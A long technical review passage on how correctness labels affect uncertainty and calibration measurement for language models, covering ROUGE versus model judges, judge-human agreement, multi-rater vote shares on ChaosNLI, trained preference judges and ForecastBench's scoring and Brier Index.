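Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, asked how much of the reported success at detecting wrong answers had come from ROUGE. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, this time without the passages. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and the other from a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These are the AUROC values for Mistral on NQ-Open, where the largest drop occurred:

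| Method | ROUGE labels | Model-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the model's answer is under its own probabilities, corrected for length. Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. It ranked fourth with ROUGE labels and first with the judge's labels. eRank, Eigenscore and LogDet use the model's internal activity.

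The paper reports the fall in perplexity's score as 45.9%, which divides the difference by the lower value. As a share of the original 0.852, the fall is 31.5%. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

ROUGE doesn't inflate every method's score on every model. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity scored 0.789 with the judge's labels and 0.733 with ROUGE. Including five example answers in the prompt narrowed the gap between ROUGE and the judge for some methods, probably because the replies then followed the format of the answer key. For Llama, the average drop for eRank shrank from 16.7% to 4.2%, but for Mistral, perplexity still dropped by 20%.

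In another test, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's replies. The AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions, even though repetition adds no information and so should not improve detection.

Length can't explain everything, however. Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (correlation −0.42), so a grader that fails long answers should have made perplexity look worse on Mistral, but perplexity looked much better. Other faults of word overlap may be responsible.

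### Length as an honest clue

In Janiak and colleagues' results, reply length still predicted the labels when a good judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied them. This suggests that length is not only a source of grading errors. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled replies had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, and only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama, length scored 0.721, behind four of the five more elaborate methods.

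This seems to contradict Santilli and colleagues, who found that length ranked last when models judged the answers. The prompts may explain the difference. A request for one brief sentence leaves little room for length to vary, whereas Janiak and colleagues found that models often ignored instructions to be concise. The models' wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as their right ones.

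They also changed the requested length. Accuracy was 0.697 with a concise prompt and 0.604 with a verbose one, and they conclude that length contributes to errors. But a judge decided which answers were correct, and a longer reply contains more that a judge could mark wrong, so part of the drop could come from stricter grading. With the verbose prompt, right and wrong answers were equally long, so a confidence score that relies on length would stop being useful when a user asked for a detailed reply.

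Answer length helps predict correctness in some settings, while in others it only seems to because of how the answers are graded. A method that uses length may get part of its score from predicting correctness, but a researcher can't tell how much if the correctness function is also affected by length.

### How often model judges agree with people

The evidence for model judges comes from comparisons with human marks. Janiak and colleagues had three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge and ROUGE each rejected 96% of the answers that the people called wrong. But the people agreed with 74% of the judge's rejections and only 40% of ROUGE's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so neither rate of agreement describes ordinary answers.

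More recent judges do better on more ordinary samples. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, used GPT-4o to mark answers to four sets of factual questions and had two people check 200 of the judgements. GPT-4o agreed with one person on 93% of them and with the other on 90%, while the two people agreed with each other on 93%. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 agreed with the same two people on 93% and 91%.

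These percentages mean that GPT-4o disagreed with both people on 10 of the 200 answers. One person disagreed with the other two graders on 10 answers, and the other person did so on 4. So on short factual answers, GPT-4o was about as reliable as a second human marker.

Medical answers are harder to match to a reference answer. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) used gpt-5-mini as a judge to mark answers about medical images. The judge was given the image, the question, the reference answer and the reply. One author, who is not a medical expert, marked 200 free-text answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, passing 105 and failing 95. Two other models marked the same 200 answers.

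| Judge | Agreement with the annotator | Failed, of the annotator's 105 passes | Passed, of the annotator's 95 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 96.5% | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.0% | 1 | 15 |

The direction of the judges' errors matters more for calibration than the total. Suppose a calibrated model gives a group of answers a confidence of 0.6, and the judges' error rates in that group match those in the table. Then gpt-5-mini would pass 57% of the answers, Claude Sonnet 5 about 62% and Gemini 3 Flash 66%. The model would look slightly overconfident when graded by gpt-5-mini and underconfident when graded by Gemini 3 Flash.

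A judge can also label the same answer differently from one run to the next. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues reran gpt-5-mini with identical instructions, 5.5% of its labels changed, and its agreement with the annotator fell from 96.5% to 93.0%. Rewording the instructions changed 4% to 6% of the labels, about as many as rerunning did. An agreement figure from a single run therefore partly reflects chance, as does a small difference between two calibration scores based on such labels.

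### What the graders could see

In all of these comparisons with references, the people and the judge had much the same task. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore their own knowledge, do no research and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Xia and colleagues gave people and models identical instructions. High agreement therefore shows that the judge can match meanings as well as people can.

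Agreement between the judge and human annotators can't show that the reference answer is right. If the answer key gives the wrong year, four careful annotators and a good judge will all mark the correct answer wrong, and they will agree perfectly. This is a modest problem with a well-made key such as SimpleQA's, and a judge that reliably matches meanings then produces labels close to the true outcomes.

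Grading the medical study's answers takes some knowledge of medicine as well as matching them to a reference. For example, "The cardiac silhouette is enlarged" counts as correct when the reference is "heart". The annotator and gpt-5-mini disagreed on seven of the 200 answers. All seven were among the 45 answers to four types of question, including questions about organs, positions and the reasons for a finding. No clinician checked the labels, so if the lay annotator and gpt-5-mini both misread a medical phrase, the error would not show up as a disagreement.

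Without any reference, agreement between graders is much weaker evidence that their grades are correct. In the earlier ten-answer example, a grader passed two well-written wrong answers and made an overconfident model look calibrated. A second grader with the same weakness would agree with the first on all ten answers, making the wrong result look more reliable.

The 90% to 97% figures come from graders who had a reference answer, so they don't support studies in which a model judges long reports, advice or arguments that have no reference answer.

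### One model as both candidate and examiner

The worst shared cause is a factual error that affects both the answer and its grade. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer with high confidence. If it then grades the answer without a reference, it will probably mark it correct. Its grading errors therefore fall on the answers in which it is most confident.

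Suppose a model gives each of 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 70 are right. If the same model grades the answers and accepts all 70 right ones and 20 of the 30 wrong ones, it appears perfectly calibrated because 90 of the 100 are marked correct. The problem is most obvious for P(True), where the confidence is already the model's own judgement of its answer. If the model also grades that answer without a reference, the test compares two judgements from the same model.

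A reference answer makes the judge less likely to pass a wrong answer, because it would have to overrule the reference to do so. Xia and colleagues had GPT-4o mark its own answers against references. They point out that their new measures, which test whether confidence stays stable when the wording changes, don't use correctness labels. But their ECE, Brier and AUROC figures for GPT-4o depend on the labels it gave its own answers. Labels from a second judge for the same answers would show how much the self-marking affected those figures.

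More often, the judge is related to the answering model. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement among the answers of five small models and used it to find confident mistakes. Their judge was Llama 3 70B, and one of the five models was the related Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a model judge partly because Santilli and colleagues had found it the most reliable option. That finding was for question answering, but Hamidieh and colleagues also tested summarisation and translation, where several quite different texts can be correct. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human marks before using it on a new task.

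They also warn that if the same model is used in both the uncertainty method and the judging, its errors will probably correlate with the scores and inflate them. They expect the effect to be limited as long as the judge makes few errors, which is reasonable when the judge has a good answer key but much less so when it has none.

### Correcting accuracy for the judge's mistakes

A researcher can measure how often an imperfect judge errs and adjust for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes, b in the earlier notation) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails, 1 − a). As before, it subtracts a from the pass rate and divides the result by b − a.

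A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of a model's answers when half are right, and 84% when 90% are right. A true gap of 40 points between two models therefore shrinks to 24.

Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people and the judge mark the same smaller set of answers. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty from both this set and the main test. They propose starting with about ten right and ten wrong answers, then adding more of whichever kind would shorten the interval most.

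Choi and colleagues found that the correction can require more human marking than it saves. With the judge above, an accuracy of 50% and unlimited verdicts, their formula requires about 640 human-marked answers for a margin of 5 points either way. Without a judge, about 380 would be enough. With a better judge, the correction can save human marking, and Lee and colleagues work out when it does.

A more fundamental limit is that Lee and colleagues treat the human marks as the truth. They assume that people either agree or have settled their disagreements by some fixed procedure. Any mistakes in the human marks therefore affect the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

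If the people who check the judge err as often as the rater in the earlier example, they accept 69% of a model's answers when only 60% are right. With enough data, the corrected accuracy is then also 69%, because the correction removes only the difference between the judge and the people. If the judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the people, its measured error rates are zero and the correction changes nothing. The noise-corrected ECE has the same weakness if its error rates come from fallible human marks.

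### Moving a judge to new material

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them saves money. Lee and colleagues show that their estimates, unlike those from some competing methods, can stay unbiased when the human-marked answers and the test answers come from different distributions. However, the formula needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the test answers, so reusing old error rates biases the estimate if the judge's ability to recognise right answers has changed, though a change in the share of right answers does no harm by itself.

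The medical study suggests that such changes happen. The judge, gpt-5-mini, passed 57% of the answers to free-text questions in SLAKE, a set about radiology images, and 18% in PATH-VQA, a set about pathology images. The annotator overturned 3 of 50 rejections in each set. But the judge rejected far more answers on PATH-VQA, so the same 6% means that it failed many more right answers there. Scaled up to the full sets, these figures give a sensitivity of about 96% on SLAKE and 78% on PATH-VQA.

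A researcher who measured the judge's errors on SLAKE and applied the result to PATH-VQA would estimate accuracy there at 19%, while the annotator's marks imply 23%. A calibrated model would also look much more overconfident on pathology than on radiology. The difference in sensitivity is uncertain because the annotator overturned only three of the judge's rejections in each set. Even so, a judge can agree with the annotator on 96% to 97% of answers in two balanced samples and still reject more than a fifth of the right answers in one of the domains.

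Confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated on new material, even when the same judge marks every answer. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and applied them to medical images. One probe, InternalInspector, had an ECE of 3.1% on SLAKE and 15.5% on PATH-VQA. Another had 20.3% and 14.9%, so neither set was harder for both probes. If a score is calibrated, at most 20% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 should be wrong. For these two probes, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations of probe, model and question set in which any answer reached 0.8.

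A hospital can use local labels to replace the fixed threshold with one that carries a statistical guarantee, and the researchers calculated how many answers it could then accept without review. The guarantee applies to the error rate measured with the judge's marks. If the error rates in the table above applied to the accepted answers, a 20% error rate according to gpt-5-mini would be about 15% by the annotator's marks, and a 20% error rate according to Gemini 3 Flash would be about 23%, above the limit the hospital had set.

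## Studies with many human labels for each item

When a grader compares an answer with a reference, the reference determines the right label, so the grader can be wrong. On other tasks, careful people disagree about the same sentence, and no reference would settle the disagreement. The model may then have to predict the share of raters who chose each label. But a model that predicts these shares perfectly still looks badly calibrated if the researcher scores it against the majority label.

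### One hundred votes per item

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which raters read a short description and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, introduced ChaosNLI, which has 4,645 items with 100 votes each. They chose items on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed, so the collection holds more disagreement than ordinary text would. On one item, all 100 raters still agreed that a man running a marathon is running. On another, raters judged whether an elderly woman making a design on a loom is sewing, and 35 called the statement correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither.

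Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested how ECE scores a classifier whose probabilities equal the vote shares. They compared this classifier with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they had trained for the task, on about 1,500 of the items. They also measured each model's distance from the vote shares, as half the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the shares.

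| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Exact vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean distance from the vote shares | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

By ECE, the classifier that knows exactly how people will vote is the worst of the three.

If 60 raters say yes to an item and 40 say no, the majority label is yes and the exact classifier gives yes a probability of 0.6. (The real items have three labels, but this example uses two for simplicity.) On items like this, the classifier always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, its confidence is 0.6 and its ECE is 0.4. Its ECE would be zero only if it gave yes a probability of 1, which is 0.4 more than the share of raters who chose it. The exact classifier also always picks the majority label on the real items, so its ECE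 of 0.25 there is one minus the average largest vote share, which must be 0.75.

The same item helps explain why temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE a lot but its distance only a little. RoBERTa picks the majority label 74% of the time, so its ECE falls as its average confidence drops towards 0.74. That figure depends on how often the model picks the majority label, not on how large each majority is. A model might give yes a probability of 0.9 on both the 60/40 item and an item where everyone says yes. A temperature that lowers both probabilities to 0.8 cuts the distance on the first item from 0.3 to 0.2 but raises it on the second from 0.1 to 0.2, so the mean stays at 0.2.

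Baan and colleagues found this trade-off in their data. After scaling, fewer items had very large distances, but fewer also had distances near zero. On average, RoBERTa's probabilities went from more concentrated than the raters' labels to less concentrated. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items themselves, so this result was close to the best that temperature scaling could do.

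*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports that, on ratings of cyberbullying severity, temperature scaling closed half the gap between model probabilities and raters' vote shares, and that a small adjustment fitted to the vote shares closed most of the rest.

### Whether the distance is a proper score

Baan and colleagues say that one advantage of their distance is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score. This is true only in the sense that, if the researcher knows the true vote share, the distance is zero for a model that reports it and positive for any other. Under the usual definition, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also gives, a scoring rule scores a prediction against an event, here one rater's vote, drawn from the true distribution.

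Suppose the model gives probability f(y) to the label y that the rater chose. The vote share for a single vote is 1 for that label and 0 for the others, so the distance is

½ × [(1 − f(y)) + (1 − f(y))] = 1 − f(y)

The first term comes from the chosen label and the second from all the other labels combined. On the 60/40 item, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.6, matching the raters, has an expected distance of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that gives yes a probability of 1 has an expected distance of 0.4, which is a better score. With two labels, this distance is the absolute difference |p − y|, which rewards false certainty in forecasts of events for the same reason.

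The Brier score against single votes doesn't have this fault, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting the vote share. On the 60/40 item, reporting 0.6 for the majority label gives an expected score of 0.24, while reporting 1 gives 0.4 (lower is better).

The flaw hardly matters with 100 votes per item, because the observed share is close to the true one, but it matters with five. If 90% of all possible raters would say yes, a random five will all say yes 59% of the time. The expected distance from the observed share is then 0.12 for a model that reports 0.9 and 0.10 for a model that reports 1. The expected squared difference is still lower for the model that reports 0.9, because the observed share equals the true share on average, however few the votes.

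*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves a similar result for model judges. The best judge predicts the majority vote when scored by accuracy, and the mean of the annotations when scored by root mean squared error.

### Calibrating with one vote per item

Because of this property of proper scores, a researcher can recalibrate a model to the vote shares without knowing any of them. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures on ChaosNLI using the majority labels, all the votes, or one randomly chosen vote per item. They then computed ECE against labels drawn at random from each test item's votes. For a larger version of RoBERTa, ECE was 27.8% without scaling, 10.6% with a temperature fitted to the majority labels, 3.2% with all the votes, and 2.8% with a single vote per item.

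They also built a small artificial example in which recalibration made things worse. One group of cases had a 70/30 split and two other groups had no disagreement. Fitting a temperature to the majority labels raised ECE against randomly drawn labels from 6.3% to 9.6%, but a researcher with only the majority labels would have seen ECE fall from 3.3% to 1.1%.

The exact classifier from ChaosNLI would have an ECE near zero if it were scored against randomly drawn votes, since 60% of the votes are yes on the items where it gives a probability of 0.6. So its poor score of 0.25 is due more to the majority label than to ECE. But a low ECE against drawn votes doesn't mean that a model is right about individual items. When Tao and colleagues replaced the majority labels with single votes, ECE fell by almost three quarters, while the Brier score improved only from 0.537 to 0.519.

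Training on vote shares can help a model distinguish contested items from clear ones. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained the same small model on ChaosNLI twice, once with majority labels and once with vote shares, and tested both versions on new items.

| | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.769 | 0.778 |
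| ECE against the majority label | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| ECE against the vote shares | 0.090 | 0.031 |
| Correlation between the model's uncertainty and raters' disagreement | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The choice of label reverses the ranking by ECE, although accuracy barely differs. Kohli also tried label smoothing, which makes every training label less certain by the same amount. It needs no extra votes, but it gives the model no information about which items people disagree on. Smoothing improved the fit to the vote shares, but the correlation did not exceed 0.49 at any of the five strengths tried.

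### A soft-label version of ECE

If vote shares are available, there is no need to draw random labels from them. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, replaces the share of positive labels in each bin with the mean of the labels, which may now be any numbers between 0 and 1:

soft-label ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |mean label − mean confidence|

With 0-or-1 labels, this is ordinary ECE. With vote shares as labels, a model that reproduces them scores exactly 0 on a sample of any size, because the calculation includes no randomness from individual votes. Leznik compared the two measures on artificial data where the true probabilities were known. When the labels were made by rounding each probability to 0 or 1, the perfect model had an ordinary ECE of 0.115 with both 500 and 10,000 cases. The same effect gave the exact classifier its score of 0.25 on ChaosNLI.

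Leznik goes further and argues that ECE gives overconfident models better scores even when the labels are random draws, because a forecast of 0.51 differs from each 0-or-1 label by about 0.5. This is wrong because ECE averages the labels in a bin before comparing them with the forecasts. Among 1,000 cases with a true probability of 0.51, about 510 labels will be 1. Forecasts of 0.51 then differ from the average label by close to zero, while forecasts of 0.99 differ from it by about 0.48. Leznik concedes elsewhere that, with random labels, a perfect model's ECE tends to zero as the sample grows.

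Like the original ECE, soft-label ECE also misses errors that cancel out within a bin. The model that gave 0.8 to both the 60/40 item and the unanimous one is wrong by 0.2 each time, but its soft-label ECE is 0 because the mean vote share in the bin is 0.8. Distances computed separately for each item show these errors.

### How close language models come to the vote shares

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that can read both text and pictures, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Five people labelled each of 225 statements twice, first with a written description and later with the photograph it described. The models' mean distance from the people's vote shares ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 with text and from 0.39 to 0.56 with photographs. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with the people's, with a median correlation of 0.24 for text and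 0.15 for photographs.

Some of that distance is noise in the votes. If an item's true share is 0.6, the share measured from five votes is off by 0.17 on average, from 20 votes by 0.09, and from 100 votes by 0.04. This noise is probably smaller for the nearly half of text items that had unanimous votes, but even a perfect model would not have reached a distance of zero.

With the photographs, disagreement fell on 63 statements but rose on 85. The photographs show details that the descriptions leave out, which can settle a disagreement but also give raters more to interpret. A vote share therefore depends on the evidence that the raters saw as well as on the item.

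Commercial models don't necessarily do better. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models to choose among 28 labels for the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments. They took 40 answers per comment from each model and compared how often each label appeared with how often three to five human raters chose it. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the models' mean divergence from the raters was between 0.45 and 0.59. A RoBERTa model trained on human labels from the same collection scored 0.30.

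These human shares are very noisy because there are few votes and many labels, but noise can't explain the whole gap. On comments where all the raters agreed, the trained model had a divergence of 0.10, while the other four had divergences between 0.31 and 0.56. Recalibration reduced the divergence by up to 14%. The method that worked best for three of the models made the fourth, Qwen3-8B, slightly worse.

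### One probability for two kinds of doubt

If a model gives yes and no a probability of 0.5 each, this may be a well-founded prediction that people will split evenly, or it may result from the model's failure to interpret the question. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, argue that a single set of probabilities can't express both uncertainty about whether the model is right and variation among people. Researchers who study calibration usually read the probabilities as uncertainty about being right, while those who study disagreement read them as variation among people.

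A proper score against a single vote doesn't separate disagreement among raters from a model's uncertainty about how they will vote. Suppose one model assigns probability 1 to an even split among the raters, while another assigns probability 0.5 to a unanimous yes and 0.5 to a unanimous no. Both should report a 0.5 probability that a given rater says yes, and both get a Brier score of 0.25 against one vote. Two votes per item would show the difference, because two raters would agree half the time in the first case and always in the second. But a model would have to report a second number to express that difference, such as the width of a range for the vote share.

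Baan and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities to represent variation among people and estimating the chance of error separately, for example with another model trained to predict mistakes. They name four difficulties in measuring that variation: most datasets have few good labels per item, nobody knows how many are enough, some labels are noise, and there may be no single human population to match.

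The number of votes needed per item seems to depend on the purpose. In Kohli's experiments, ten votes per training item gave at least 87% of the improvement in fit that 100 votes gave. Learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50 votes per item. These numbers come from one task with three possible labels and may not hold elsewhere.

A cheaper option is to ask a few raters to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024) did this with two or three people per item in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*. Four trained models and an untrained one ranked in the same order whether they were scored against these estimates or against 100 votes. The method suits this task because the three labels lie roughly on a line from false to true. When labels don't, the method loses information, because raters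 split between "correct" and "incorrect" can produce the same average as raters who all give a middling estimate.

Noise in the votes affects scoring even for clear items. If one rater in ten clicks at random between yes and no, an item on which all attentive raters say yes will have a yes share of 0.95. A model that assigns yes a probability of 1 then looks overconfident, and training on the votes would lower that probability toward 0.95.

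Differences between subgroups cause a separate problem, even when every rater is careful. If a population has two equal groups, and 90% of one and 30% of the other say yes, the overall share is 60%. A model that reports 0.6 matches the combined votes exactly but is off by 0.3 for each group. If the next dataset draws more raters from one group, the same model will look miscalibrated.

### Judges trained to predict preferences

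Developers often use language models to judge which of two replies people would prefer, but a model that outputs only the winner gives no indication of how close the vote would be. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to output the probability that a rater would prefer the second reply.

They compared two ways to use about 50,000 votes. One collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs of replies and trained the judge to write the vote share. The other collected a single vote on each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (p − y)² for a stated probability p and a vote y. This reward is one minus the Brier score, so the judge maximizes its expected reward by stating the vote share, even though it is never shown that share. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) also trains judges to match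 the distribution of human annotations, but uses the full distributions as targets.

The table shows Gemma's results on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each.

| Method | Mean squared error against the vote shares | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.126 | 0.118 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Trained on single votes, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.088 |

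The paper reports that training reduced mean squared error by 18% to 51% and ECE by 4% to 45%. Much of this improvement is possible without training. On Gemma, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of any method and did better than training on vote shares on both measures. On Qwen, training had a clearer advantage. Training with the Brier reward also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the replies. Qwen picked the same winner in both orders 90% of the time, up from 50% before training.

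Single votes did better than vote shares here. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of pairs. The two methods also used different kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

A more serious reservation is that the votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model playing randomly chosen personas, and not from people. The results therefore show that a small model can learn to predict the distribution of a larger model's answers. The check against people used 1,000 items with three human annotators each, and it measured only agreement with the majority, not whether the judge's probabilities matched human vote shares. Agreement was 73% for Gemma with the Brier reward and 66% for GPT-4.

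### When agreement is the right target

When the task is to predict which of two replies people prefer, each vote is an outcome, because the event being predicted is that a randomly chosen person picks the second reply. The same is true of predicting whether readers find a remark rude. There is no separate correct answer that all the voters could have missed, though the researcher still has to specify which people the prediction is about.

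Medicine is different because a later test, such as a biopsy, can show whether a diagnosis was right. In Leznik's main example, a radiologist is 70% confident that a scan shows cancer. Leznik treats 0.7 as the right answer for a model given the scan, whatever the biopsy later finds. That is reasonable if the radiologist is calibrated. But suppose radiologists give 100 scans a probability of 0.7 each, and biopsies find cancer in 50. A model that copies the radiologists has a soft-label ECE of 0 and an ECE of 0.2 against the biopsies.

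Many tasks involve questions of both interpretation and fact. A loom is a machine for weaving, so some of the 35 raters who were sure that the woman at the loom was sewing may have confused the two crafts. Others may have taken "sewing" loosely. Both groups count the same in the vote share, and asking raters how sure they are may not distinguish them. Average confidence on Riedler and colleagues' six-point scale was 5.4 when all five people agreed on a text item and still 4.7 when they split three to two.

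The instructions to raters can help in choosing what to score a model's probabilities against. Baan and colleagues cite a distinction between instructions that ask raters for their own view and instructions that ask them to apply one standard. The vote share is a sensible target when raters give their own view. When they are asked to apply one standard, disagreement means that somebody has misapplied it, so a correction for raters' errors, like the one Hanada and Futami propose, makes sense.

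Strong agreement among raters can hide a mistake more completely than a split vote. If 95 of 100 raters share a misconception, a model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.95 gets a perfect distance, a perfect soft-label ECE and the best possible expected Brier score against the votes. The same problem can affect preference judges. If 80% of people prefer a fluent reply that contains a false claim, a calibrated judge gives that reply 0.8, which will badly mislead a developer who reads it as the chance that the reply is correct.

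Li and colleagues also tested their judges on pairs in which one reply was verifiably better, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They gave each judge every pair in both orders and combined the two verdicts. Gemma, trained with the Brier reward, was right on 46.6% of the pairs, and GPT-4o on 50.9%.

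## Forecasts scored against real events

Forecasting comes closest to removing raters, and any misconceptions they share, from the label. When a model gives a probability that inflation will exceed 3% next month, the answer doesn't exist yet, so no developer can have trained the model on it. A persuasive explanation can't change the answer either. The forecast is only a number, so scoring it doesn't require a correctness function. The question also fixes the event in advance, so a model can't improve its Brier score by choosing what to predict.

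Some forecasting questions take years to resolve. To avoid the wait, researchers score forecasts against the crowd's forecasts in the meantime, or test models on events that have already happened. But scoring against the crowd measures agreement with other forecasters instead of accuracy, and models may have seen the outcomes of past events in their training data.

### How ForecastBench turns a forecast into a score

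*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark made up only of questions with no known answer when the forecasts were submitted. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and now releases 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, such as whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. They come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people already bet on the answers or submit forecasts. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and regularly updated data, such as stock prices or riot counts.

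Ten days before the forecasts are due, the organisers fix the questions and record each market's price. On the main leaderboard, called the tournament, models are given this price and may use web search and other tools. They give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, each for a different date between a week and ten years ahead.

Software updates the scores every night. A dataset question gets its Brier score when its resolution date arrives. A market question can stay open for years, so until it resolves, its score is the squared difference between the forecast and the crowd's latest forecast. When the site resolves the question, the software rescores the forecast against the outcome.

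The second score can rank models in the opposite order from the first. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, that year. AI did solve one. If ForecastBench had asked this question with a crowd forecast of 0.05, a model that said 0.4 would have scored 0.12 while the question was open, and a model that copied the crowd would have scored a perfect 0. After the question resolved, the first model would have scored 0.36 and the second 0.90.

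Forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions, some much harder than others, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe how the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. It takes the difficulty of a market question from the market's own Brier score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, read the details from the benchmark's published code. If p is the forecast, y the outcome and m the market price on the day the forecasts were due, then

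adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

If the event happens, a forecast of 0.8 against a market price of 0.9 scores 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, and a forecast of 0.6 against a price of 0.5 scores 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, which is better than the market. If the price is calibrated and the forecaster knows nothing beyond it, the expected adjusted score is (p − m)², the squared distance between the forecast and the price. The benchmark uses this same distance to score open questions, so a forecaster can score below zero only on resolved ones.

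Dataset questions have no market price, so the software treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's general level and a question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the scores together. Suppose models A and B score 0.10 and 0.20 on one question, and B and C score 0.30 and 0.25 on another. B is 0.10 worse than A, and C is 0.05 better than B, so the software estimates that C is 0.05 worse than A, although A and C never answered the same question. These indirect comparisons become less reliable as the chain of forecasters linking them gets longer. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters from July 2024, so comparing them depends on such a chain.

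### The Brier Index

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index instead of a Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. On market questions, the software first adds a constant to the average adjusted score to return it to the ordinary Brier scale. The constant is the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The overall index is the unweighted average of the market and dataset results.

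Because of the square root, the index for a single question depends on the absolute difference |p − y|, which rewards reporting more certainty than one has. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after readers objected. They calculate that for ten independent questions with a true probability of 70%, the best report is already very close to 70%. The square root also doesn't change the leaderboard order, because the software takes it only after averaging.

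The added constant causes more confusion because it changes as new questions resolve. Dominus calculates that it rose by 37% between April and August 2026. Over that period, the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173.

Percentage comparisons also depend on the constant. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* converted the index back into Brier scores and put the best AI system's error on market questions about 50% above the superforecasters' (0.059 against 0.039). With the August constant, the same forecasts would differ by 33%. The difference between the adjusted scores, 0.020, is the same with either constant, so it is safer to quote.

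### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In autumn 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). In March 2026 the best systems had an index of 67.9, compared with 70.6 for the superforecasters (higher is better). If progress continued at its past linear rate, the best systems would match the superforecasters in May 2027.

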